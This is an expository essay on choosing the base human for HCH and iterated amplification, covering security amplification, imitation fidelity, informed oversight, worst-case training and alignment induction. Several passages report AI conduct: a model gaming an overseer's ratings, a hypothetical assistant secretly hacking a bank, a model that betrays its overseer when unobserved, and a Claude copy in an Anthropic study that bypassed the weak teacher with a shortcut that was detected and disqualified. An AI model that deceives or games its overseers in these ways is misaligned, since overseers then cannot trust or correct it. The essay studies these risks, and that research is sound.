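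For this to help, the pieces have to be simpler than the question they came from, which isn't automatic. Christiano measured the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability of getting Q from the random mix of strategies described earlier, which produces a subquestion of some other question half the time. A subquestion that arises from many different questions is therefore likely to turn up, and counts as simple. If H splits a question into N pieces, a piece is simpler than the original as long as the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that could have led to that piece. With 16 pieces, the limit is 1/32, so each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from.

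H has to write general subquestions and leave out most of the background, so that each one reveals little about Alice's question and leaves less room for something harmful. "What does borrowing £40,000 over five years at 8 per cent cost?" could come from thousands of questions, while "Should the baker by the canal, whose lease ends in May, borrow £40,000?" could hardly come from any but hers. This goes against what makes someone a good colleague, because people who hand over work are usually right to explain the context. Christiano was sure his definition of complexity wasn't the right one, though he expected that somebody could find a better one.

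He illustrates the method with a person who behaves badly after reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each word goes to a different copy, no copy needs to see the whole phrase. Other copies can work with its meaning through pointers, for example by asking whether someone is doing the activity that a particular word names. They might still produce the phrase by chance, so they should vary their wording. An attacker then has to find a situation where the copies are likely to say exactly those words despite trying to be unpredictable.

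How small does the set of inputs have to be? Christiano said he would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and fairly unsafe with a number like 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. Taking these as the numbers of possible inputs, and converting them into bits with a base-2 logarithm, gives about 27 and 100 bits. Saunders worked out what such limits would allow a copy to see:

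| What a copy sees | With 10⁸ possible inputs (probably safe) | With 10³⁰ possible inputs (probably unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | About 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Pixels of an image with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

He estimated that the same limits would allow 10 to 38 words of typical English, because most combinations of words never occur. Even so, a copy held to the safer limit of 10 words could read only one short sentence from Alice and would have to know everything else about her through pointers.

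Nobody has found the real limits by experiment, and small inputs don't remove every danger. The copies can together run any computer program, so one critic warned that a message could contain a harmful one, which they would carry out one step at a time without any single copy behaving badly. The program might also be harder to notice because each copy sees so little. Christiano later added a note to his proposal, in which he said that working through pointers can't amplify security on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. The idea has attracted little attention since. A reader who later searched the forum where most of this discussion took place found one passing mention in three years.

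### The impoverished overseer

Small inputs also prevent H from using many of H's own abilities. Someone who speaks French and English well can translate a sentence by reading it, but can't write down everything this involves. If no copy may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the system may be unable to use French at all and can only suggest looking in a dictionary. Christiano accepts this, and says the proposal replaces the original human with an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions.

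Dai argued that understanding and helpfulness would disappear in the same way. He noticed that when he tries to help someone, he builds up a picture of the person, uses it to work out what they mean, and looks for an action that satisfies the request, respects their values and keeps them in control. He can't explain most of this, any more than a translator can explain how they choose a word. Copies who each see only a fragment would take requests too literally and often miss ambiguities.

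For example, Alice writes from her kitchen at five in the morning, "I'm short of dough until Friday." Someone who sees the whole message, knows her rent is due on Friday and remembers that she complained about it yesterday will probably guess she means money. A copy who sees only "dough" can still list both meanings, and other copies can ask which is more likely for a baker, but they will probably decide she means bread. They could look up her rent, but the person who would have thought to ask about it is the one who read the whole message.

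In the comments, Dai asked Christiano to work through a sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds. Christiano's method was to divide the sentence in two at every possible point, ask what each half might mean, and ask how plausible each combination was. The sentence has 20 words, so there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep dividing it until only single words remain, but these involve only 210 different phrases. Christiano thought the copies would find the obvious meaning, but might need a very large search of how people use similar expressions to find the subtler one Dai had in mind.

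Christiano's main answer was that the copies can learn a good way to use outside sources, including human translators, and store what they find, so they don't have to supply this knowledge themselves. Saunders gave an example in which no copy knows that a vase is breakable. The system knocks it over, receives a complaint, and adds "vases break" to its records. Next time, a copy looks up the vase and handles it more carefully, even though H has learned nothing.

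Dai doubted that this would be enough. If the finished system gets its understanding from elsewhere, it's unclear what the literal-minded copies contribute that ordinary machine learning wouldn't. Outside people can also be corrupted if the system shows them large pieces of a problem, and the system may then learn from what they say. If it shows them only small pieces, it loses the same knowledge it lost with H. Dai also asked how the copies would find the source of an error in a large tree. Someone correcting translation software can see that an intermediate result makes no sense, but the copies no longer have that ability.

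Christiano called the essay a reasonable but not decisive objection. He and Dai disagreed partly about what counts as failure. Dai had imagined asking an AI to make money and discovering that it had secretly hacked a bank because it didn't know he would disapprove. Christiano regarded this as incompetence, and thought a competent system would probably avoid it. He would call the system incorrigible only if it hid the hacking because it knew Dai would object. He wants the core to avoid that kind of concealment from the start, and expects its understanding of people to improve as amplification continues. Dai replied that until its understanding improves, the system will either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't think such a system would necessarily be more dangerous, because understanding the user is only one of the things that make an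 assistant safe.

Another commenter worried about knowledge that people can hardly put into words, such as a founder's sense of what a company is for. If a programmer's assistant lacks it, the programmer can undo the mistake, but a new chief executive who lacks it may ruin the company. Christiano thought that simple reasoning could prevent many such disasters. Judging whether a permanent agreement is a good one takes great skill, but almost anyone can notice that it is permanent and check with somebody first. In the bakery, a copy who knows almost nothing about Alice can still ask whether she could get out of a contract. This habit of checking seems the most useful piece of common sense to preserve in a restricted H, although splitting a question can hide the need for it, as with the 36 small contracts.

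Some evidence suggests that people can judge well with little context. In the single-step film-review experiment described earlier, Ought (2020) found that evaluations of the main claims without any supporting argument did no better than chance at telling true from false, while evaluations that used one or two levels of argument did better. But the steps were in ordinary English, with no limit like the ones in Christiano's proposal. Christiano's evidence for much smaller inputs was three rounds of an informal game in which two people argued about what an image showed and the judge could look at no more than one pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. Three rounds is very little evidence, and the players had seen the whole image.

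Dai's 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, also includes corrigibility. Saunders has been more hopeful but unsure. He expected copies with plenty of information to be competent but open to corruption, and heavily restricted copies to be safe but perhaps not competent enough. He didn't know whether any design in between would be both safe enough and competent enough.

He also warned that it is easy to combine the advantages of two different proposals. In the high-bandwidth version of HCH, a sensible person reads a question and thinks it over, but Christiano's hopes rest mainly on the low-bandwidth version. Someone may find HCH plausible because they imagine the high-bandwidth version, then become more confident because Christiano thinks the approach could work. A reader can check which version a proposal uses by asking how much each copy may see. If the inputs come from a small,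 fixed set, a table could in principle store all of Bob's answers, so his warmth and good sense are no reason to expect more from the system than a table could provide.

For a system that someone might build soon, a well-briefed H with a manual and fairly large inputs seems the most sensible choice. Saunders thought high-bandwidth oversight might serve as a fallback if nothing better were ready, provided builders used it only for limited tasks and a limited time. This H should know enough about alignment to understand why the rules exist, because someone who understands a rule is more likely to notice when following it would defeat its purpose.

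The table below shows who needs each trait in Saunders's three designs, assuming Bob sees enough of each question to use his judgement. The smaller his inputs, the more the middle column resembles the last one.

| Trait | Bob with only his common sense | Bob with a manual | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful intent | Bob needs a great deal, because the safety argument rests on it | The team needs it, and Bob needs enough to apply the manual honestly | Only the team needs it |
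| Caution | Bob needs it for every unfamiliar question | The team writes most of it into the rules, and Bob needs it where they run out | The team must include a check for every danger |
| Knowledge of alignment | Bob needs it but probably lacks it | The team needs expert knowledge, and Bob needs to know the reasons for the rules | The team needs expert knowledge, because nobody can make up for a gap later |
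| Rule-following | Bob needs little, because he has few rules | Bob needs a great deal, along with the sense to report a rule that doesn't fit | The program follows every entry exactly, including the wrong ones |
| Common sense | Bob needs it throughout | Bob needs it for misspellings, odd requests and gaps in the manual | The team must anticipate whatever common sense would have caught |

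## Checking what the trained model keeps of the human

The traits a builder looks for in the base human, H, are useful only if the model keeps them through distillation, and training doesn't produce the perfect copies that HCH assumes. Even with a careful and honest H, the builder needs to know how the trained model differs from H, because some differences are much more dangerous than others.

### Exact and inexact copies

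Yudkowsky doubted that short-lived copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, but he found the idea of imitating people exciting. An exact imitation of a person does what the person would do in every situation, so it is as well-intentioned as they are. He considered Christiano reasonably aligned and said he was "pretty much okay" with handing someone like him the keys to the universe, since he expected to get them back.

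Ordinary training gives no such assurance, because of a problem Yudkowsky calls "X and only X". Suppose trainers want a system to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and does nothing else. They can test and reward the solving (X) by running the program on thousands of scrambled cubes and counting its moves, but they can't check this way that it does only that. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also changes the computer's memory in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals. If the system exactly imitated a trusted programmer instead, the program would contain a hidden transmitter only if that programmer would have put one there.

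Unfortunately, exact imitation is demanding. Yudkowsky pointed out that it's easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a famous nineteenth-century player, than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An exact imitator of H needs all of H's abilities and must also reproduce H's limits, so Yudkowsky thought it would probably have to be more capable than any human. Builders would then need a reason to trust this powerful system to imitate H faithfully. If they had one, they could presumably use the same reason to align a powerful system directly, and wouldn't need HCH.

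If a builder settles for an inexact copy, the copy's safety depends on the kind of errors it makes. Yudkowsky thought that a system which behaves exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber" would still be fairly safe. It would write worse programs and miss some good ideas, but it would be no more inclined than the real Christiano to hide a transmitter.

He was much less comfortable with a system whose answers merely resemble H's. A 2,000-character payment instruction that differs from H's only in two digits of the account number is 99.9 per cent identical, but it sends the money to a stranger. A random error of this size would rarely do much harm, but a malicious system could choose which two characters to change.

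Being indistinguishable to a human judge is weaker still, because the system may differ from H in any way the judge can't detect. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a training method with the same weakness. One model writes an answer, another tries to tell whether a model or a human wrote it, and the first is rewarded for fooling the second. A better detector helps, but Yudkowsky thought the detector would have to be at least as intelligent as the imitator, and that builders would need a reason to trust it too. So if a company reports that nobody could tell its model's answers from H's, that result depends on how good the judges were as well as on the model.

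Even when each copy is as accurate as the evidence allows, their combined work can also be wrong. Suppose H always adds £5,000 for unexpected costs to one of Alice's two budgets, building or equipment, and always chooses the same one. The model has learned that H does this but not which budget H chooses, so its best prediction for each is a 50 per cent chance of an extra £5,000. If a different copy prepares each budget and independently adds the money with that probability, a quarter of the time neither adds it and another quarter of the time both do, so the total is wrong half the time.

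In effect, the tree contains many people who resemble H but differ wherever the model is unsure about H. Christiano was optimistic that such a group could still do useful work. Its members would also share slightly fewer faults than exact copies would. But H's habits won't fit together reliably unless the model has learned them in detail, so a builder should prefer an H who works in a consistent way and can explain it.

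### Why comparison with H isn't enough

The obvious test is to give H and the model the same tasks and look for differences. Yudkowsky estimated how much of this testing a builder would need to catch a model that imitates H faithfully until it detects an opportunity to attack. In his example, the tree sends a quadrillion messages, and an attack can succeed by corrupting any one of a billion of them. The model can therefore imitate H faithfully on all but about one message in a million.

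Each comparison with H therefore reveals very little. If an honest model and a dishonest one start out equally likely, and n days of H's work reveal no difference, the odds against the dishonest model are only

1 / 0.999999ⁿ ≈ e^(n / 1,000,000)

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes roughly 7 million days of human work, or about 19,000 years. Yudkowsky doubled this to allow for dishonest models that happen to guess well. One person can't do that much work, and he thought that finding even 100 people trustworthy enough to copy was "a huge damned ask."

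Christiano thought builders could probably rule out each bad model without the number of samples growing in this way, and called this a tricky but manageable mathematical problem. Neither of them gave a proof. The estimate also assumes builders can only compare outputs. If they could see what the model was preparing to do, they might not have to wait for the one message in a million.

### What Christiano relies on instead

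Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem of X and only X, but he didn't think it was plausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", and wanted to ensure that their mistakes came from incompetence and not from pursuing some harmful goal of their own. He relied on two things for this, and said that if he were convinced either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

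The first is informed oversight, where whoever judges a model's action can find out everything the model knows about how good that action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a stronger agent, B, that rewards a weaker agent, A. When A takes an action y, B gives A a reward B(y), which should reflect the action's true value, U(y). If B(y) is a good enough estimate of U(y) given what A knows, A does best by trying to do what B wants. But B may fail to give such a reward even if B is more intelligent than A.

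This is because B can be more intelligent than A and still not know what A saw. Say a model compares flour suppliers for Alice and takes one mill's prices from a page it knows is two years old. H is much better than the model at choosing suppliers, but H sees a neat table with a clear recommendation and gives it a high rating. The model learns that old prices are acceptable as long as H doesn't find out where they came from. To prevent this, H has to know what the model knows about the prices, but doesn't have to fully understand how the model works.

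Christiano hopes that amplification will keep the overseer more capable than the model. H and the helpers might also use a system that shares much of the supervised model's internal machinery and can explain that model's decisions. In the first rounds, H has little help and may have to understand simple models directly with whatever tools are available. Builders therefore have a reason to choose someone who will say "I can't tell why this answer is good" and withhold approval, even when the answer looks fine.

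The second is training for the worst case, so that a model never fails catastrophically even on unusual inputs. Christiano mainly wants to remove "malign" failures, where the model uses its intelligence to do harm, rather than "benign" ones, where it is incompetent. He has described three ways to look for malign failures.

In adversarial training, another system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the builders train the model on what it finds. Christiano pointed out that the search may miss some failures. In his hypothetical example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 25th takes just over a year and the 30th takes 34 years. Searching ten times faster finds only about three more failures in the same time. The model will face far more inputs in use than its builders can test.

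Verification tries to prove that no input produces a bad result. Nobody can write down everything that counts as bad, so Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of H as the standard and checking the fast model against it. The proof would then be only as good as the slow model. A critic also expected verification to need far more comparisons than training.

The third approach, transparency, is to look inside the model. Christiano compares a model under training to people aliens have trained to do mathematics. The aliens test only behaviour, so they conclude that the people will faithfully solve any problem. If the aliens could read minds, they might learn that the people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would try to escape if they could. Similarly, a model that would betray H under certain conditions may be checking for those conditions during training, and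 builders might be able to see this, though they can't yet do so reliably.

All three methods depend on someone who can recognise a catastrophic answer. So on Christiano's account, H has to demonstrate good work and also be a good judge of work that H didn't do. A builder who chose H only for H's own answers hasn't tested how well H judges other work.

### Language models that imitate particular people

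Nobody has distilled a chosen H, but researchers have asked language models to imitate thousands of ordinary people. These experiments give some evidence about which parts of a person are hard to copy.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The study's current revision gives this material to Claude Opus 5.5, a leading language model of 2026, and asks it to answer as each person would. The table shows how often various predictions matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld the answer to each question they tested.

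| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey | 72.8% |
| A smaller model given the same material and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row sets the upper limit, because people don't always agree with themselves and a copy of H shouldn't be expected to match H more closely than H does. Always giving the most common answer is a reasonable lower limit. Demographic facts close about 5 per cent of the gap between these limits, and the interview and survey close about two thirds, which is a good result for a model with only a few hours of material from each person.

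The model did much worse at predicting what people did with money. In games where participants could share it, keep it or trust others with it, the simulation with both the interview and the survey missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice every time gave an error of 0.28, so the extra information about each person brought no improvement. When people repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show people's values without showing how those values affect what they do when something is at stake. This is worrying for a builder, who wants to copy how honestly H acts, not how H describes that honesty.

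Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They tested "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' answers across 164 kinds of response. In all, 1,784 people took part.

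Accuracy here is one minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of each answer scale. The twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and one given no information about them scored 0.734, so hundreds of personal answers made almost no difference. Random answers scored 0.629, so a figure like 0.748 can make a model seem more accurate than it is.

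The twins were only slightly better at predicting how people differ from each other. The average correlation between people's responses and their twins' was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographic facts alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also differed less, on average, from those of the model given no information about individuals (0.175) than from those of the people they were imitating (0.252).

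Park and colleagues found the opposite on this last point. In a test with 200 participants, their fullest simulation agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent. The two groups used different models and questions, and the Columbia team deliberately chose unfamiliar studies. The Columbia team's main results came from GPT-4.1, but newer models and a version trained on the participants' data didn't do much better. It seems likely that models can now imitate a person's attitudes on familiar subjects fairly well but fall back on generic behaviour in new situations, which a copy of H deep in a tree will often face.

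A builder chooses a particular H because H is unusual in some way. Perhaps H always points out the weak parts of their own work, or is suspicious of plans that look too efficient. If training pulls the model towards an average helpful person, the model will lose these traits first, though it may still sound as conscientious as H. Its generic behaviour may also be decent. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more trusting than the people they imitated, and found some evidence that the twins gave more socially acceptable answers.

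Both studies also found that models tend to be too rational. The twins in the Columbia study displayed near-perfect knowledge where people had gaps, and they failed to reproduce some well-known biases. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point about the calculator, because a model can know more than someone and still be unable to imitate them. A builder may be glad to lose H's arithmetic mistakes, but losing H's doubts would be more serious, because an H who doubts they can handle a task asks Alice before acting, and a model without those doubts may not.

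The models in these experiments learned about people from interviews and surveys. In iterated amplification, a builder would train on thousands of H's actual decisions in the same kind of work, which should help considerably. H can also make copying easier by learning what the current model can imitate and working that way, for example by writing out steps that H would normally do mentally. But neither study tested whether a model can learn one person's way of dividing up questions, so the builder will have to test this.

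### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

Training can also copy too much. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls. They had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers unrelated to owls, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers, it became fond of owls too. They found the same effect with harmful tendencies, and when they used computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

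This would be alarming if it applied to H, since it would mean that H's private prejudices could reach the model through perfectly innocent answers about flour. However, the researchers did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. The mathematics explains why the starting point matters. Say the teacher's weights are the starting weights plus a small change Δ, and J describes how the model's outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in its weights. A student with the same starting weights, trained to match the teacher's outputs, takes a first step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

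Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the examples are about, and it usually moves the student closer. The student may also pick up things unrelated to the subject of the examples.

H is not a language model with slightly altered weights, so there is no Δ for the student to follow. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that H's unrelated traits will pass through neutral data. H's traits can still pass through in the ordinary way if they affect the answers. If H dislikes debt, their choice of subquestions will contain evidence of it, and a model may learn a pattern that human reviewers miss.

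In each round of training, the new model learns from answers that H produced with the help of the previous model, and a builder may well start both from the same base model. An unwanted trait in the previous model could then pass to the new one through replies that H read and found harmless. Nobody appears to have tested this in iterated amplification, where H's own decisions are mixed with the previous model's replies and might weaken the effect. The possibility is still a good reason not to treat H's approval of each answer as proof that the training data are clean.

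### A student more capable than its teacher

If the model is more capable than H, it might learn what H was trying to do and ignore H's mistakes, or it might learn the mistakes too. A network can learn the right pattern despite random labelling errors, but it learns consistent errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced a way to study this with language models. A weak model stands in for the human and labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers measure how far the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

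They use a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model gets when trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the best possible score is 80, a student with a PGR of 0.23 gets 64.6 per cent right, and one with a PGR of 0.97 gets 79.4.

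Those two values of PGR come from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers spent seven days improving the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.97, which means the student did almost as well as if its teacher had made no mistakes.

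The method did less well elsewhere. It scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the ones used to develop it. Anthropic cautioned that the Sonnet 4 trial was simple and tested only one idea. So a strong student can sometimes avoid almost all of its teacher's errors, but builders can't assume that a method that achieves this on one task will do so on another.

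The score also requires known answers, both to train the model that sets the upper limit and to mark the student. No such answers exist for how much risk Alice should accept or when H should stop and ask her. Relying only on the score can also lead to the teacher being bypassed. One of the Claude copies noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer without using the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified this. The shortcut at least produced correct answers in mathematics, but on moral questions only H defines a good answer, so a student that learned to bypass H would lose that standard.

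Without known answers, builders can measure only how often the model agrees with H, and this rate is hard to interpret. Suppose H is right on 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions and the model agrees with H on 80 per cent. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if it disagrees only where H is right, to 100 per cent, if it disagrees only where H is wrong. Someone has to read the disagreements to find out which are errors.

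### Checks after each round

H′ predicts H's individual decisions, and X gives the whole team's answers. Both models need checking. H can check H′ directly, even late in training, because each decision remains small enough for a person to make.

Before training starts, the builder should collect perhaps 1,000 such decisions from a small version of the tree, have H make them, and keep them out of the training data. H should repeat some of them a few weeks later to show how consistent H is. At five minutes each, 1,000 decisions take about 83 hours. A test of this size can barely detect a fall in agreement from 95 to 93 per cent, so a smaller one would miss gradual losses.

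The builder should then give the same questions to the original base model with no information about H, since high agreement between H and the trained model may otherwise mean very little. If H and the base model agree on 850 of the 1,000 decisions, a trained model could agree with H on all of those and on only 50 of the other 150. It would score 90 per cent but would have lost H's answer on two thirds of the decisions where H differs from the base model. The builder should therefore score those 150 decisions separately.

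Some tests should make H's good traits costly, because the money games suggest that a model can learn someone's stated values without learning how they act. For example:

- Give the model a plan of its own with a hidden flaw, and offer a better rating if the plan looks finished. An H who volunteers weaknesses would mention the flaw.
- Ask for a quick decision on something Alice can't undo, after she has asked not to be disturbed, and see whether the model contacts her.
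- Tell the model that its previous answer was wrong when it was right. A careful H would look again and say so, without simply giving in.

The builder should also include questions with known answers that test for H's faults. If H used to round small risks to zero, the builder should ask the model several questions about parts with a 0.05 per cent chance of failing. To check for unwanted traits from the helper, the builder could train a second student from a different base model on the same data. A trait that appears only in the student that shares the helper's base model needs investigating, although the two students may differ for other reasons.

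X is harder to check, because H may eventually be unable to judge its answers. The builder can randomly sample X's answers and have H and the helpers work through the same questions again in full, with H reviewing individual steps and asking where the information came from. The builder should compare each round's results with the original H's answers as well as the previous model's. If every model keeps 98 per cent of a trait from the one before, the loss looks small in each round, but only about 82 per cent of the trait remains after ten.

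When one of these checks finds a serious failure, training the model until it passes is risky. Christiano warned, in the case of transparency, that repeatedly removing the failures builders can see may leave only the ones they can't understand. He thought that a project without great confidence in its methods should treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework its approach before continuing.

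## Weighing the choice of human against the choice of protocol

How much the choice of base human, H, matters depends on the protocol, which is the set of rules for dividing questions, combining answers and training the model. Even if a builder chooses an excellent H and confirms that training has preserved H's traits, the system could still be bad because of how the copies of H work together. A system built from an ordinary person could be good if the protocol gives that person few chances to do harm. Researchers disagree about whether any protocol can reliably turn many good people into a good system.

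### Good people in a bad bureaucracy

When Yudkowsky asked what a large tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who each live for a day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, so well that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Yudkowsky argues that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even if the person inside doesn't, and that this leaves the person with no influence. For example, if the room orders dinner, the person can't make it order a dish they like.

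In Yudkowsky's view, people's good intentions affect only what they understand. Suppose that kind people fill the room and carry out a program that designs neural networks, and that they may depart from the instructions whenever they see fit. They don't understand the design, so they don't know which departures would prevent harm.

Christiano agrees that a system made of good parts may not be good. But he replied that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and that it comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for the plan that scores best on a fixed description of what Alice wants. He hopes to start with weak agents that don't optimise in these ways, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat.

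He has also described how well-meaning copies might introduce harmful optimisation by accident. They might combine two innocent questions, as in the example of Alice's partner, or some ideas might spread through the tree more easily than others. If copies tend to pass on advice that sounds urgent, the most common advice will eventually be whatever sounds most urgent, whether or not it helps Alice. Christiano thinks applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve this second problem, but he says researchers lack the tools to analyse it.

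Some good properties of a group follow from what each member does, even when nobody sees the whole. If every copy passes on any warning it receives, a warning from the bottom of the tree will reach the top. In the ten-level tree, copies have to pass it up nine times. If each does so 99 per cent of the time, the warning arrives 91 per cent of the time, but if each does so 90 per cent of the time, it arrives less than 40 per cent of the time. So this property depends on both the protocol and H's diligence. Whether a plan is good for Alice doesn't follow from the individual steps in this way, because every step can look harmless while the whole plan hurts her, as with the 36 flour contracts.

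Christiano needs a property that copies can check locally and that also rules out harmful optimisation across the whole tree. He hasn't defined harmful optimisation precisely, so nobody can yet test whether a tree avoids it. Yudkowsky would need to show that a tree can't become highly capable unless the copies run something they don't understand. His Chinese Room shows only that copies can run something they don't understand. Christiano's gap is more urgent for anyone building such a system, because they will be relying on the property he hasn't defined.

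Yudkowsky also questioned Christiano's comparison between amplification and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo searched through possible moves, trained a network to predict the results, and used the improved network in its next search. The rules of Go determined who won, so the training had an external standard. Yudkowsky imagined a different network, trained only to predict what it would output after more computation. If the extra computation stops improving its moves, training stops helping too, and nothing in the training shows that it is playing badly. HCH is more like this second network because its only final score is H's judgement. A poor H is therefore a more serious problem in HCH than in a system whose builders can check the results independently.

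### Passing alignment up the chain

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, questioned the step from one model to the next. In the training loop, H checks that the first model is aligned, then checks the second with the first model's help, and so on. Armstrong called this "alignment induction" because it resembles a proof by induction. If the first model is aligned, and every aligned model leads to an aligned successor, then all the models are aligned.

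His earlier essay, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, argues that nearly all systems are aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Each new model in the loop takes on harder tasks and has more options than the last, so showing that it still does the old tasks well isn't enough to show that it is aligned. A model may also behave well only because it is too weak to do otherwise or hasn't found a particular harmful plan.

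Christiano confirmed that he meant something stronger than good behaviour. An aligned model must also judge more powerful models in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to judge the models after them. Armstrong accepted that this makes the induction work, but found it much less intuitive. For any definition of alignment, he expected one of four results:

- The property doesn't carry over from one model to the next.
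- It does carry over, but only because the definition already includes everything people value, so the induction achieves nothing.
- It carries over but is too narrow to make a powerful system safe.
- It carries over and gives a safe system, but one or two steps would have been enough.

He thought the first three were more likely, though he presented this only as an intuition. A commenter replied that early models don't need a fixed account of what people value. They could treat how best to help as an open question, keep asking, and defer to the answers for many rounds. This is close to what Christiano means by corrigibility, and it offers a way the induction could be useful.

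Another commenter pointed out that small risks add up. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving alignment, 100 steps preserve it 90 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps only 37 per cent. A builder could make each model easier to check by increasing capability more gradually, but this would require more steps. Some faults also look trivial until the system is highly capable. One reader imagined an AI that uses 1 watt at first and ten times as much after each improvement. Few people would object in the early rounds, but after ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts.

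These objections affect the choice of H because H does the first check. Someone who treats colleagues and neighbours well has shown how they behave with one person's powers. An overseer also has to foresee how a small fault in today's model would look in a much stronger one, and people get little practice at this in ordinary life. Nobody has checked H the way H is supposed to check the first model. One commenter observed that H has parents too, so the induction has no proper beginning.

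### What might replace the person

Yudkowsky gives the choice of person the most weight, at least for exact copies, and he named Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, as people he considered reasonably aligned. But because he doubts that anyone could build exact copies safely, his view gives little guidance about the inexact copies that training produces.

Christiano thinks it may be possible to replace H's judgement with an explicit core of reasoning. The idea comes from low-bandwidth oversight. If people who see only very simple questions are still universal, then a table of their answers, consulted enough times, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. If people are universal at all, some such table must exist, because it could include every question a person can express in a lifetime. Finding a small one probably requires a better understanding of intelligence.

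Christiano expects the core to capture how people work out answers to questions such as which theory of rational decision is correct, not the answers themselves. If researchers understood the core, they could analyse the system more easily and perhaps verify parts of it.

His estimate of about 50 per cent for an explicit core assumes that amplification works well. A builder who puts the chance of amplification working well at 40 per cent should therefore put the chance of an explicit core at only about 20 per cent. Nobody has written an explicit core, so a builder who wanted to start now would have to choose a person.

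Saunders thinks the team that designs the system matters most. If he is right, replacing Bob with someone equally diligent who follows the same manual should change very little, while replacing the people who wrote the manual could change a great deal.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay, who had been working with Ought, thought that building a system out of human work might make it safer, but was quite uncertain how much. The commenter hoped researchers would study what large trees look like in practice, because the moral problems might lie in a few specific questions that people could test very thoroughly. If so, a builder could choose very carefully who answers the moral questions and let any competent person do the arithmetic. The tree would no longer have the same person at every point, but this might be a better use of a limited supply of trustworthy people.

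These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different systems. The choice of person is crucial if the model copies everything about them, but hardly matters if the person only looks up entries in a table that other people have checked.

### Copying H or pleasing H

The training method also changes how much H matters. In imitative amplification, the model learns to answer as H would with help from copies of the model. In approval-based amplification, the model learns to produce answers that H, with the same help, rates highly. Evan Hubinger compares the two in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

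With unlimited data and perfect training, imitation leads to HCH, a tree that contains only humans. Hubinger expects the safety of that tree to depend heavily on who the humans are and how they work. The tree is attractive because builders can control what the humans do, and so have a chance of ensuring that all the optimisation comes from the humans. Approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model is trained to win the approval of a person who is consulting another model trained the same way. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that this tree is safe, because any of the models might learn to game the ratings.

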